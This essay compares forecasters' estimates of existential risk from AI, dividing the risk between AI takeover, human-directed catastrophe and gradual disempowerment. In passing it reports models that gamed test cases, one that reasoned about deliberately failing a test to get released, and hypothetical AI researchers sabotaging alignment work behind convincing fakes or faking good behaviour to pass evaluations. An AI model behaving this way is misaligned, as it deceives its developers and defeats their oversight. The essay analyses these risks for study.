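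| The AI does what its operators want, and they are malicious or hungry for power | Human-directed |
| The AI serves what humanity thinks it values, but humanity is wrong about its values | Remainder |
| The AI isn't an agent, but its intended use upsets something else, such as nuclear deterrence | Remainder |

Ord's slow slide does not clearly fit any category in this list. It could count as takeover if the systems that end up with power have aims of their own, or as part of the remainder if no system ever seizes power.

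Aird then offered three readings of the 1 in 10. It might cover all five kinds, it might cover only some because Ord considers the others negligible, or it might leave out serious kinds because Ord didn't estimate them directly. Aird was unsure which was right, but he doubted that Ord would call the other kinds negligible, since the table includes a risk as small as 1 in a billion. He tentatively thought that at least the first four kinds could contribute substantially, and that none of the four mattered more than the other three combined. His view would imply that takeover accounts for at most half of the risk from those four.

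Turning the readings into ratios requires assuming the missing figure for human-directed catastrophe. The assumed figures in the next table, and the ratios calculated with them, are not Ord's views.

| Assumption | Takeover | Human-directed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1 in 10 covers everything: 6 points for takeover, 2 for misuse, 2 for the rest | 6% | 2% | 3 to 1 |
| The 1 in 10 is all takeover, and misuse is negligible, at 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% | 100 to 1 |
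| The 1 in 10 is all takeover, and all "other anthropogenic risks" are human-directed AI catastrophes | 10% | 2% | 5 to 1 |
| The same, and all engineered pandemics are too | 10% | 5.3% | 1.9 to 1 |

If the 1 in 10 covers every kind of AI catastrophe, Ord's only indication of how it divides is his statement that takeover is the most plausible kind. That puts takeover ahead of misuse by an unknown margin. If he thought misuse negligible, the ratio of takeover risk to misuse risk is very large, but its exact size depends on what he counted as negligible.

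The remaining reading is that Ord took misuse seriously but didn't estimate it directly. His total of 1 in 6 covers all existential risk, so it should include the risk from misuse. That risk can't be among the unforeseen ones, because he foresaw it. That leaves mainly the other anthropogenic risks and the pandemics, which is why the table uses those two lines.

Both bottom rows are limits, and the truth can't be very near either of them. Aliens and microbes from Mars don't involve people directing AI to do harm, and people could build a lasting dystopia without AI. The pandemic line also covers many causes that don't require AI. When Koehler asked Ord why he rated engineered pandemics so much more dangerous than natural ones, he named accidents with diseases that scientists had made more dangerous in the laboratory, biological warfare, and cults that want to kill everyone. He thought accidents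 contributed little, and that the figure was high mainly because someone might deliberately try to design a disease that kills as many people as possible. Much of the 1 in 30 is therefore human-directed, but he explained it without mentioning AI.

The ratio could fall further if the 1 in 10 also includes misuse. Using the top row's invented division and counting all of both other lines as human-directed gives 6% for takeover and 7.3% for human-directed catastrophe, a ratio of 0.8 to 1. Human-directed catastrophe comes out ahead only under several generous assumptions at once, so Ord's 2020 figures favour takeover, though they don't support any particular ratio.

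### Critics who would lower the numbers

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at 0.1–1%, which is 10 to 100 times lower than Ord's figure. He said that unaligned AI was the only line of Ord's table with which he meaningfully disagreed, though he would probably lower the other human-caused risks too. He thought it would be very hard to kill virtually everyone, and that history suggested civilisations recover. Complex societies arose independently several times, and even collapses as severe as the Bronze Age collapse reversed within a couple of thousand years.

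Aird asked Garfinkel what made up his 0.1–1% estimate of the risk from AI. It might be mostly an AI system seizing power, a more gradual loss of human influence, or deliberate misuse. Or Garfinkel might have rejected all the specific stories and kept a general feeling that something as big as advanced AI could go badly wrong. The answer affects how much he and Ord disagree, because Ord's estimate is for unaligned AI. If a good part of Garfinkel's range is misuse and none of Ord's estimate is, they disagree about takeover by even more than a factor of 10 to 100.

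In his book, Ord replies to this sort of scepticism by imagining a reader who puts the AI risk at 1 in 100. He says their views are not so far apart, because it doesn't take that much evidence to move someone from one number to the other, and either number would make AI a key global priority. This is a fair defence of working on the problem, but it doesn't help divide the risk between takeover and misuse. If the takeover estimate falls from 10% to 1% and the misuse estimate stays the same, the ratio of takeover to misuse also falls tenfold.

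A critical review by Fodor (2020) disputes Ord's estimates for both AI and engineered pandemics. Fodor accepts Ord's 50% for the arrival of AI that outperforms people at essentially everything, though he doubts that AI researchers are good at forecasting it. He then gives 10% each to three further steps: the AI gains enough power to displace humanity, it has a reason to do so, and its dominance lasts.

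0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

Ord and Fodor agree about AI's arrival but disagree about the chance of catastrophe after that, which Ord puts at 1 in 5 and Fodor at 1 in 1,000 (calculated). Ord cites Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan as people with only human intelligence who gained a large share of the world's power. Fodor objects that none of them was among the great minds of his generation. They took over existing institutions and commanded loyalty and fear, which he thinks an AI without a body would struggle to do. He also argues that Ord assumes a machine that maximises a reward, whereas people often settle for what is good enough, and that an AI able to make its own decisions might not keep harmful aims forever.

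Ord estimates the risk from pandemics by multiplying the probabilities of five steps. A pathogen that could cause extinction must be possible (1%), people must become able to make it this century (10%), someone must make and release it (20%), governments must fail to contain it (10%), and medicine must fail to stop it in time (10%).

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000002, or 1 in 500,000.

The 1% is so low because a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people to cause extinction, if about 7,000 survivors are enough to rebuild. The deadliest disease he considers comparable kills about 90% of those it infects. He adds that the makers would need to test a new pathogen on many people without anyone noticing, and that containing it in even one country would probably prevent extinction.

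Fodor's estimates lower both risks but greatly widen the ratio between them. Ord rates unaligned AI three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, while Fodor's estimates make it 250 times as dangerous (both ratios are calculated from their estimates). Part of the gap arises because they count different outcomes. Fodor's five steps for pandemics lead only to extinction, while his steps for AI also count survivors living under permanent machine rule. Ord's pandemic estimate includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, which a disease could cause without killing 99.9999% of people.

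One commenter, an AI researcher, put other numbers into Fodor's steps for AI and got about 1%. Those steps describe one AI system gaining power over everyone, which the commenter thought unlikely because he expected many systems to exist at once. When he allowed a large share of them to take power together, his estimate rose to about 8%, close to Ord's. Choosing the wrong scenario can evidently lower an estimate as much as optimism about its steps. He also thought it almost certain that AI rule would last once it began, where Fodor had given 10%.

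Fodor also complains that Ord never explains how he derived his probabilities. The 50% and 80% Ord gave in the interview partly explain this, but the 80% is itself a judgement that he doesn't break down further. In the book, Ord says he knows more about the risks than he could fit into a few pages.

In his 2024 talk, Ord acknowledged that language models are not inherently agents, so the threat from reward-seeking machines, which he had concentrated on in the book, didn't directly apply to them. He called this a big deal. By November 2025, he thought reinforcement learning had made the newest models more like agents again. On the podcast *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he described models that wrote programs only to satisfy the known test cases, and one that reasoned about deliberately failing a test so that its developers would release it.

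### What Ord has said since

In his later talks and interviews, Ord has distinguished misuse from misalignment but has not given a separate probability for either. He also appears never to have replaced his 1 in 10 estimate.

He came closest to revising it in the 2024 talk, where he repeated 1 in 10 for unaligned AI and 1 in 30 for pandemics. He expected the audience to want new figures, but he had rounded the originals heavily (he had warned that each could easily be wrong by a factor of three) and didn't think any of them had moved far. He thought nuclear risk had risen and climate risk had fallen, while AI and pandemic risk had seen a lot of change in no clear direction. He thought the shift to language models had had mixed effects on AI risk, racing between companies had increased it, and governments' new interest had reduced it.

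In May 2025, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, asked Ord whether his 1 in 10 estimate had gone up or down. He said he wasn't sure. He considered it lucky and unplanned that models trained on human writing learn a great deal about human values, but he had also seen evidence that companies would cut corners to win the AI race. The question was about humanity losing most of its potential "due to AI", with no mention of alignment, and Ord accepted the wording. This is only weak evidence that his figure covers every kind of AI catastrophe, because people seldom correct an interviewer's paraphrase.

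He was much clearer about the different dangers that November, in *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*. He described four scenarios:

- AI takeover.
- Human takeover, in which a person uses AI to seize power or to keep it illegitimately. It might be an elected leader with an army of loyal drones, or the head of an AI company who asks a superintelligent system how to rule through a puppet politician. At the extreme it could end in a world dictatorship.
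- Extinction through technologies that people develop with AI's advice, above all biological weapons.
- Gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems outcompete people for jobs and income until they hold most of the money and then most of the power.

Ord said he didn't know which of the four poses the most risk. In 2020 he had called an AI system seizing control the most plausible existential risk from AI, so he seems to have become less confident that AI takeover ranks first. He also said that takeover by AI and takeover by people are closely connected. An AI system powerful enough to seize the world by itself could also seize it for someone who asked, if nothing stopped that person from using it. An advance in AI therefore tends to raise both probabilities, so its effect on their ratio is unclear.

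Ord's "I don't know" doesn't give a ratio between AI takeover and human-directed harm. He never gave the scenarios equal weights, and not knowing which danger is greatest is different from thinking them equal. Equal weights would make human takeover and AI-assisted weapons together twice as likely as AI takeover, or just as likely if gradual disempowerment counted as takeover. The list also puts biological weapons among the dangers of AI, whereas the 2024 talk put them among the pandemics, so anyone who updates his table from both sources could easily count the same attack twice.

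Ord's 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong* is mainly about when powerful AI will arrive and whether it will speed up its own development. He described four ways such a speed-up could be dangerous, including a misaligned system building misaligned successors and power becoming concentrated in whoever gets there first. He didn't say which of these two worried him more. He used a 1 in 100 chance of human extinction as an example for people who are nearly certain that AI is safe, not as a new estimate of his own. Even at that level, he pointed out, the expected death toll is 80 million, more than in the Second World War.

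In the interview, Wiblin says Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, meaning systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the speed of scientific progress. In 2020 Ord gave a 50% chance that AI more intelligent than humanity would arrive within a century, which is a similar but not identical milestone. If he now expects a 50% chance by 2038, his chance for the full century must be higher. Suppose it is 80% (an invented figure). Keeping his 1 in 5 would raise the risk from unaligned AI to 16%, while keeping that risk at 10% would mean lowering the 1 in 5 to 1 in 8. Ord has published neither calculation. His uncertainty in May 2025 about which way the risk had moved would make sense if he now thinks powerful AI is more likely to arrive this century but less likely to end in disaster if it does.

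## Alexander and Critch: takeover counted first, everything else second

Scott Alexander and Andrew Critch each first estimate the chance that people lose control of the earliest very powerful AI systems, then the chance that something else goes wrong if people keep control. The second danger matters only if the first is avoided, so the second estimate has to be multiplied by the chance of avoiding the first before the two can be added. Critch has already made this adjustment, but Alexander apparently hasn't.

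### Alexander's 20%

Alexander's forecasts in *My AI Opinions* (2026) start with a "point of no return", after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity and could keep itself running without people. An AI might reach it by becoming able to kill everyone at once, or by controlling so much of the government and economy that people could no longer coordinate to change course. In the scenario he considers most likely, AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs in 2031 and passes the point of no return around the late 2030s or early 2040s.

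He gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems past this point will want to eliminate humanity. He would raise that to 50% if companies pursued safety only as far as normal business incentives encouraged. By his figures, the extra care companies now take removes 60% of the risk. Christiano's figures for human-built AI were similar, at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent a takeover and 15% with the efforts he expected.

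The 50% reflects arguments on both sides. Values like ours are a tiny fraction of possible values, so an AI will probably end up with different ones and have a reason to remove people who get in its way. Many current systems also cheat on their tasks. On the other hand, language models seem friendly and know a lot about human values, and developers can use that knowledge by having AI grade AI during training. Alexander also takes some comfort from research on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it behave badly in many others, because good behaviour might spread in the same way.

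His argument for the lower figure is that AI could do the alignment research. An AI might not need to be smarter than the best human researchers to solve the problem, because a company could run millions of copies of it for what would amount to centuries of work. If such an AI arrives before one that can overpower humanity, it could solve the problem in time.

A misaligned researcher might fail on purpose. Alexander replies that it would still want to do the research properly, because it would want its successor to share its own aims and not some other system's. It would then have to do good work while handing people convincing fakes, which is harder than just doing bad work and gives them more chances to catch it. He admits that most of the smartest alignment researchers are much more pessimistic than he is, and he suspects that he is hopeful about their techniques because he doesn't understand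 them well enough to see the flaws.

Alexander's 20% is close to Christiano's 22% and Ord's 1 in 5, and all three assume that very powerful AI exists, but Alexander counts only AI systems that want everyone gone. An AI that pushes people aside and lets them live belongs in his second step. The comparable part of Christiano's 22% is the 11% for takeovers that soon kill most people, and Alexander's estimate is nearly twice that.

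### The "additional 30%"

If the first AI systems past the point of no return don't eliminate humanity, Alexander sees an "additional 30%" chance that human potential is permanently curtailed in some other way. His total depends on how one reads "additional 30%".

If the 30% applies only to the futures that remain: 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.30) = 0.44, or 44%.

If it is 30 points of the whole: 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50, or 50%.

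His wording fits 44% better. The sentence opens with "if", so the 30% applies only when that condition holds. "Additional" makes sense as a further risk for people who have escaped the first one, though it might also suggest simple addition. For the total to be 50%, the chance within the condition would have to be 37.5%. His other forecasts don't settle which total he meant. His 40% chance that the world of 2100 looks like utopia to its inhabitants is compatible with either.

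Alexander keeps what he calls his p(doom) at 20%, which matches neither total. He considered lowering it to 12% because he sees a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause in AI development. He decided against it, partly because a pause is more likely in futures that were already safer, and partly because a pause would mostly delay the danger. He calls dictatorship a "sub-existential" catastrophe, so by "doom" he seems to mean something close to extinction. The comparable total for existential catastrophe in Ord's broader sense is 44%.

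The 30% covers several different causes. The AI might be partially misaligned and limit human potential for its own reasons, which would usually count as takeover. It might be aligned to a regime with abhorrent values, which would be human-directed harm. Or something might go wrong on the way to superintelligence, such as nuclear war or a bioweapon that kills everyone. A bioweapon is a human-directed AI catastrophe if people use AI to make and release it. Nuclear war is harder to classify because Alexander imagines the side losing the AI race attacking the side about to win, which is a human decision but need not involve giving orders to an AI.

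He doesn't say how much each cause contributes. The divisions in this table are invented, and only the 20% and the 24 points come from his figures.

| How the 24 points might divide | Takeover | Human-directed | Remainder | Takeover to human-directed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third each to partial misalignment, abhorrent regimes, and weapons and war, with the last left unclassified | 28% | 8% | 8% | 3.5 to 1 |
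| The same, with weapons and war counted as human-directed | 28% | 16% | 0% | 1.8 to 1 |
| Nothing for partial misalignment, and everything else human-directed | 20% | 24% | 0% | 0.8 to 1 |

Human-directed harm is more likely than takeover only if it accounts for more than 20 of the 24 percentage points. That seems unlikely given that the list begins with partial misalignment, so Alexander probably considers takeover more likely. If the 30% instead means 30 percentage points of the total probability, human-directed harm would need to account for more than two-thirds of them, which is more plausible.

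Another of his guesses suggests that weapons and war are a fairly small part. He gave humanity a 5% chance of destroying itself with bioweapons during a thirty-year pause in AI, and a 5% chance of doing so with nuclear weapons, though he called these "fake numbers". Spread evenly, the two risks together come to roughly 3–5% over ten to fifteen years, which is about how long he expects before the point of no return. This is only a rough estimate, because a race to superintelligence could easily be more dangerous than a pause.

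The order of counting also affects the shares. Suppose the 20% risk from AI and the 30% risk from everything else were independent, so that in some futures a nuclear war destroys civilisation before an AI that would have killed everyone can do so. Counting AI first gives it 20 points and everything else 24. Counting everything else first gives it 30 points and AI 14. The total is 44% either way, but the 6 points where the risks overlap go to whichever is counted first.

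### Would a coup be hard to organise?

As a company nears superintelligence, Alexander expects a temptation to align it to a few people and shut out everyone else. Those people might run the company, the government that controls it, or a faction within that government. He can't construct a plausible scenario for the company version, because the chief executive would have to recruit members of the alignment team, as well as security staff who ought to notice unauthorised changes to the AI's values. He compares this to a hospital chief getting doctors to kill his political enemies through deliberate medical errors. Such conspiracies are rare and difficult, presumably because anyone the chief approaches can refuse or expose the plan.

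A weakness of the comparison is that the hospital chief has to commit a new crime for every victim, whereas a company's conspirators would have to corrupt the AI only once, and its copies could carry out the rest of the plan.

There is also a tension with Alexander's own first step. He expects AI to match top human alignment researchers in the early 2030s, and hopes that millions of copies will do alignment research. By the time a coup is worth attempting, AI may make up much of the alignment team, and perhaps much of the security staff. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI which reliably does what its operators want gives them immense power by replacing the people they used to need. Tom Davidson's analysis of AI-enabled coups makes much the same point.

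Alexander could answer that someone must first make the AI staff loyal to the chief executive, and that this would take a conspiracy while humans were still doing the checking. This is a good answer if the plot depends on a secret loyalty, but it works less well if the AI systems openly obey whoever runs the company, because the chief executive could then give the order.

Alexander finds the government version scarier, though he thinks the public, at least in the United States, would have many chances to learn about it and prevent it. A government can also apply pressure without a conspiracy, as in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk. *AI 157*, an edition of a regular AI news roundup, reported that one prediction market put the chance of the declaration at 37% and another at 22%. The threat was far short of a coup, but officials were openly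 trying to coerce an AI company. The betting supports Alexander's point that the public would hear about such an attempt. It is less clear that they could stop it, and his reassurance doesn't extend to countries where the public has little say.

He also argues that a secure dictator would have little reason to be brutal, but this concerns how bad a coup would be, not how likely it is.

He is optimistic about bioweapons partly because he expects companies to train their closed models heavily against helping with such weapons, and expects a ban on open models, which anyone can download, after the first "warning shot". By this he means an AI disaster or near-disaster that scares people as much as the September 11 attacks did. But he gives only a 50% chance of a warning shot before the point of no return. If none comes by then, he is relying on open models becoming too expensive to develop.

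### Critch's 85%

Critch's split, from 2024, is much more pessimistic. He gave humanity about a 15% chance of surviving the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The other 85% has two parts:

- A 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first few AGI systems in a way that leads to extinction. He put 28 of these points before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040.
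- An additional 50% chance that people avoid this but gradually cede control of the Earth to AI, and die out as a result. He put 40 of these points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the 2040s.

Critch used the same word as Alexander, "additional", but he added the two numbers himself, so his 50% is a share of all futures. To compare it with Alexander's 30%, it has to be divided by the 65% of futures that get past the first danger:

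0.50 ÷ 0.65 = 0.77, or 77%.

The same calculation works for Christiano, whose 24 points outside takeover are 31% of the 78% of futures without one.

| | First step: AI takeover | Second step: catastrophe if the first is avoided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | 31% (calculated) | 46% |
| Alexander, 2026 | 20% | 30% | 44% (calculated) |
| Critch, 2024 | 35% | 77% (calculated) | 85% |

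Christiano and Alexander give nearly the same probabilities at both steps, although they count different outcomes in each. Critch differs from them mostly at the second. Replacing his 77% for the second step with Alexander's 30% would lower his total from 85% to about 55%, while replacing his 35% for the first step with Alexander's 20% would lower it only to about 82%. The difference at the second step is larger than the gap between 77% and 30%, because Critch counts only extinction, while Alexander also counts futures in which people survive under a terrible regime.

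### How an economy could stop needing people

Critch calls the second path "industrial dehumanization". It starts after people have built AGI that is obedient enough to do any human job on request. Companies use it to automate one industry after another. Critch calls the industries that make and maintain machines the machine economy. They include mining, materials, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy consists of industries that serve people and are of no use to machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment.

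Once AI runs the whole machine economy, that economy can sustain itself without human workers or customers. It keeps growing while the human economy shrinks, and people eventually die from pollution, a shortage of resources, armed conflict, or all three.

People could presumably stop this at many points. Critch explains why they wouldn't by pointing to "successionism", the acceptance of machines as a successor species that will replace humanity within our lifetimes. He expects 1–10% of people to willingly tolerate the process and gain power from it until they too die and AI replaces them.

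Their motives vary. Some people care more about their own goals than about what happens to everyone else, and some can't think beyond the next few years. Others think humanity deserves to die out, regard AI systems as humanity's children, or have fallen in love with one. They can build the same things without agreeing or even telling one another their reasons. Critch thinks solving the obedience problem would not prevent this kind of extinction, because an AI that obeys such people is aligned with its users.

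From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch estimates that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, are comfortable with human extinction in the service of some other goal. This is a personal impression of one profession, and even if it is right, it shows only that some powerful people would let the process continue. For the 77% estimate to hold, everyone else would also have to fail to stop them.

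A commenter under his post doubted that they would fail. People who strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's money and political power, so the hard part would be agreeing that extinction was coming and what to do about it. AI could help with both, and a slow decline would leave years to use it. This seems a strong objection to a figure as high as 77%. Critch's best reply may be that opposition has to be organised to be effective. He thinks survival depends on worldwide coordination to protect the industries that serve people, because those industries would then have the money and the motive to lobby for human interests. He co-founded a healthcare company partly for this reason.

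Another commenter asked how people could keep that kind of influence over regulation without economic, political or military power. Critch agreed that they couldn't. He said that, almost by definition, humans must keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction, and that 15% was his estimate of their chance of succeeding.

### Two paths or one?

The same commenter questioned whether the second path was separate from the first. They argued that AI able to cause extinction through loss of control within a decade would need technology so advanced that industrial dehumanization would be redundant. Even if people had nominally solved the control problem, they expected someone to kill everyone with that technology fairly quickly, deliberately or by accident, long before the economy displaced people.

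Critch replied that he counts any extinction that follows a loss-of-control event in the 35%, even if industrial dehumanization causes the deaths, because people can no longer prevent them after that event. The 50% covers only futures with no such event. He also agreed that if everyone is dead by 2035, loss of control is the most likely reason, because his second path takes longer.

The rule ensures that he doesn't count any future twice, but it doesn't resolve the other half of the objection. Critch's split has no category for a human-directed catastrophe in which someone uses obedient AI to kill everyone quickly. War appears only as one of the ways industrial dehumanization might kill people. The split also doesn't cover coups that leave people alive, which would fall somewhere within his 15% for survival.

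Critch and Tsimerman used the opposite order in their taxonomy a year later, considering the AI last. If a government and an AI that people could no longer control both meant to kill everyone, the catastrophe would be attributed to the government under the taxonomy and to loss of control under the 2024 rule.

### Where Critch's 50% belongs

Industrial dehumanization doesn't fit either side of the split well. No AI has to seize power or disobey anyone, and most of the people involved don't intend the result. But in the end only machines remain, and some people knowingly helped bring that about.

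| If the 50% counts as | Takeover | Human-directed | Remainder | Takeover to human-directed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 85% | 0% | 0% | No ratio |
| Human-directed | 35% | 50% | 0% | 0.7 to 1 |
| Neither | 35% | 0% | 50% | No ratio |

Christiano would probably count most of this risk as takeover, since his definition doesn't require AI systems to seize power. It could also be called human-directed, because the successionists own the machines and give the orders. But only those who want humanity gone are clearly using AI to cause a catastrophe, while others merely tolerate one, and Critch doesn't say what share of the 1–10% the first group makes up. The rest of the risk fits best in the remainder, with Critch and Tsimerman's story of the solar panels that cover the farmland. On that reading, the largest part of Critch's estimate is almost no help in judging whether AI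 systems or their owners are more dangerous.

### Gradual disempowerment

In the position paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a similar decline that doesn't depend on anyone welcoming it. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI replaces human labour and thought, that need weakens in all three at once. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing governments and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers.

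David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, told Wiblin in August 2025 that he put the chance of doom by 2100 at 70–80%. He used "doom" to mean the destruction of much of what humanity values, and argued that it could happen even if AI systems faithfully follow their operators' goals. His estimate is close to Critch's 85% but covers a longer period and a broader outcome.

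Critics doubt that everybody would lose power. In one forum debate about the paper, a sceptic argued that ordinary selfishness would prevent it, because shareholders and board members would vote to keep their power, and if the AI obeyed them, some humans would stay in charge. The sceptic also thought that keeping everyone alive would be cheap, since feeding the world costs only around 1% of global output and that share would shrink as AI made the economy larger.

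An opponent replied that a company which spends nothing on humans would outcompete one that does, and that investors would move their money to it. By the end, though, the opponent seemed to accept a different outcome, in which most people lose control and a few keep it. That outcome is still frightening, but it is power concentration, and much of it would count as human-directed harm. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly guesses that other versions of gradual disempowerment are about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, and asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerged. If that is right, Critch's 50% is far too high, or much of it belongs in another category.

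Another commenter thought the slower dangers much more likely than a sudden takeover. They gave about 40% to something like gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy, 20% to scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims from its developers, and about 10% to a direct takeover by such an AI once developers had taken precautions. They compared the problem to climate change, where scientific consensus about dire consequences has not produced enough action. AI companies already know the risks but carry on because each believes someone else would build the technology anyway. An AI could also gain influence without legal rights by working through a person who lends it a bank account and a name.

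On these figures, the slower dangers are four times as likely as direct takeover (calculated). But the 40% combines futures in which a few people hold all the power, which are mostly human-directed, with futures in which no human holds any, which mostly belong in the remainder. If, for illustration, three-quarters of the 40% were power concentration, human-directed catastrophe would be three times as likely as takeover. If only a tenth were, takeover would be two and a half times as likely as human-directed catastrophe.

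## Estimates that cover only one side

Christiano, Ord, Alexander and Critch all described at least some of the danger outside AI takeover, even where they gave no separate number for it. Many forecasters estimate only one danger. Suppose someone gives AI takeover a 10% chance this century. The remaining 90% covers every future without a takeover, from a flourishing democracy to a permanent dictatorship enforced by obedient robots. The same person could consistently put human-directed catastrophe at 1%, making takeover ten times as likely, or at 40%, making takeover a quarter as likely.

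One-sided estimates do have an advantage, which is that people who concentrate on one danger tend to show more of their working.

### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021), a report the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gives the most detailed working. It estimates the probability that, by 2070, AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith focuses on what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, using a model of the world accurate enough to predict what they would gain from having more power.

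His argument has six steps, and each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

1. People can build APS systems and can afford to (65%).
2. They have strong incentives to do so (80%).
3. APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems people deploy do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage between them (65%).
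5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe (95%).

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that happen without one of the steps in his estimate. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity even though there was no strong incentive to build it.

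The third and fifth steps do the most to keep the result low. On the third, Carlsmith worried that developers pick systems for how well they perform, without controlling or understanding the systems' goals. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and he expected testing to reveal many problems in advance. A system could fake good behaviour to pass the tests, though he thought this would require a fairly specific set of incentives, and developers would be looking out for it. On the fifth step, he pointed out that $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of the end of human control. People would have time to react, at least if AI improved gradually. He was less hopeful that they would react well, because the least careful developers would put pressure on everyone else.

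Carlsmith's 5% allows for the chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070. Dividing it by his 65% probability that someone can gives about 8%, which is less than half of Ord's 1 in 5, Alexander's 20% or Christiano's 22%. Someone who now considers that first step almost certain would also get about 8% from Carlsmith's other five probabilities.

Carlsmith was unsure of these numbers. When he put pessimistic and optimistic values into the six steps, the result ranged from about 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he didn't say which steps had changed or give a new calculation.

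Several readers thought that multiplying the probabilities of many steps biased the estimate downward, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step tends to lower the product. In response, Carlsmith tried a version with three steps (65%, 35% and 20%), which again gave about 5%, though he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also argued that a forecaster who skips the steps may forget how many things have to go wrong. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objected that Carlsmith had framed the problem as avoiding a catastrophe. Lifland thought that people need to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and that this requires a chain of successes.

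### The futures Carlsmith set aside

Carlsmith deliberately left out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people, and those in which misaligned AI does damage without seeking power. When he shared the report on a forum, under the title *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter asked for his estimate of all existential risk from AI. The commenter explained that a narrow definition of "risk from misaligned AI" leaves some of the danger counted only in the wider total, so readers who see only the narrow figure may feel safer than they should. For instance, deciding that a slow slide into rule by AI doesn't count as power-seeking could sharply lower a takeover estimate while leaving the actual risk unchanged.

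Another reason the same commenter wanted the total was that some people are more optimistic than others about everything, which makes it hard to compare one person's 5% with another person's 20%. These differences in optimism affect the relative sizes of one person's estimates less, and a split shows those relative sizes.

A second commenter asked whether it mattered much that an AI system was the one taking over. Carlsmith had listed eleven ways such a system could gain power, and the commenter thought ten of them would work equally well for a small group of people in control of advanced AI. The commenter suggested that replacing "misaligned AI system" with "power-hungry small group" throughout the report might not change the argument much.

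The obvious exception is the third step. A group that wants to rule through AI needs the AI to obey, so it benefits in exactly the futures where Carlsmith's argument for takeover breaks down. His own numbers show how large that part of the future is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.31, or 31%.

The 31% is the chance that people can build APS systems, have strong reasons to, and don't find safe ones much harder to build than dangerous ones. Carlsmith's calculation counts all of it as free of takeover, which is reasonable for his purpose. But if, to take an invented figure, one in six of those futures ended with a small group holding permanent power over everyone else, human-directed catastrophe would be as likely as takeover, at about 5%. Carlsmith gave no figure for this share, and his 5% would be the same if it were one in two or one in a thousand.

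### MacAskill's 3% and Lifland's 35%

The philosopher William MacAskill put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover this century at around 3% in an endnote to his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Lifland replied the same year in *My take on What We Owe the Future* that he was 90% confident this was too low. His own estimate was 35%, based mainly on Carlsmith's six steps with the deadline moved from 2070 to 2100.

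| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Lifland, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 75% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% |
| Nearly everyone permanently loses power | 40% | 80% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **35%** |

Lifland's extra thirty years explain little of the difference. He gave the first step 80%, compared with Carlsmith's 65%, and that change alone would raise Carlsmith's total from about 5% to about 6%. Using Lifland's numbers for only the third and fifth steps would raise it to 19%.

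On the third step, Lifland thought that controlling an agent much more capable than you is very hard, and compared it to a child having to hire an adult to run the child's company. He saw little reason for hope in existing alignment methods. His best hope was that less dangerous AI could help with alignment research, an idea Alexander later relied on too. On the fifth, he thought few systems would be capable enough to do $1 trillion of damage but not capable enough to complete a takeover. He still allowed for a disaster that scares people into acting, and for the possibility that killing everyone is really hard.

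Lifland was also influenced by two reviewers of Carlsmith's report who were far more worried than Carlsmith. Nate Soares gave AI doom by 2070 a probability of more than 77%, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave it 65%. Samotsvety, a forecasting group Lifland belonged to, added to his pessimism, though he had expected plenty of scepticism from its members, who were chosen mostly for their track records. Almost all of them gave at least a 5% chance that AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and the group's combined estimate for a takeover by 2100 was 25%, provided no other catastrophe came first. Lifland said he could imagine ending up anywhere between 10% and 90% after more thought.

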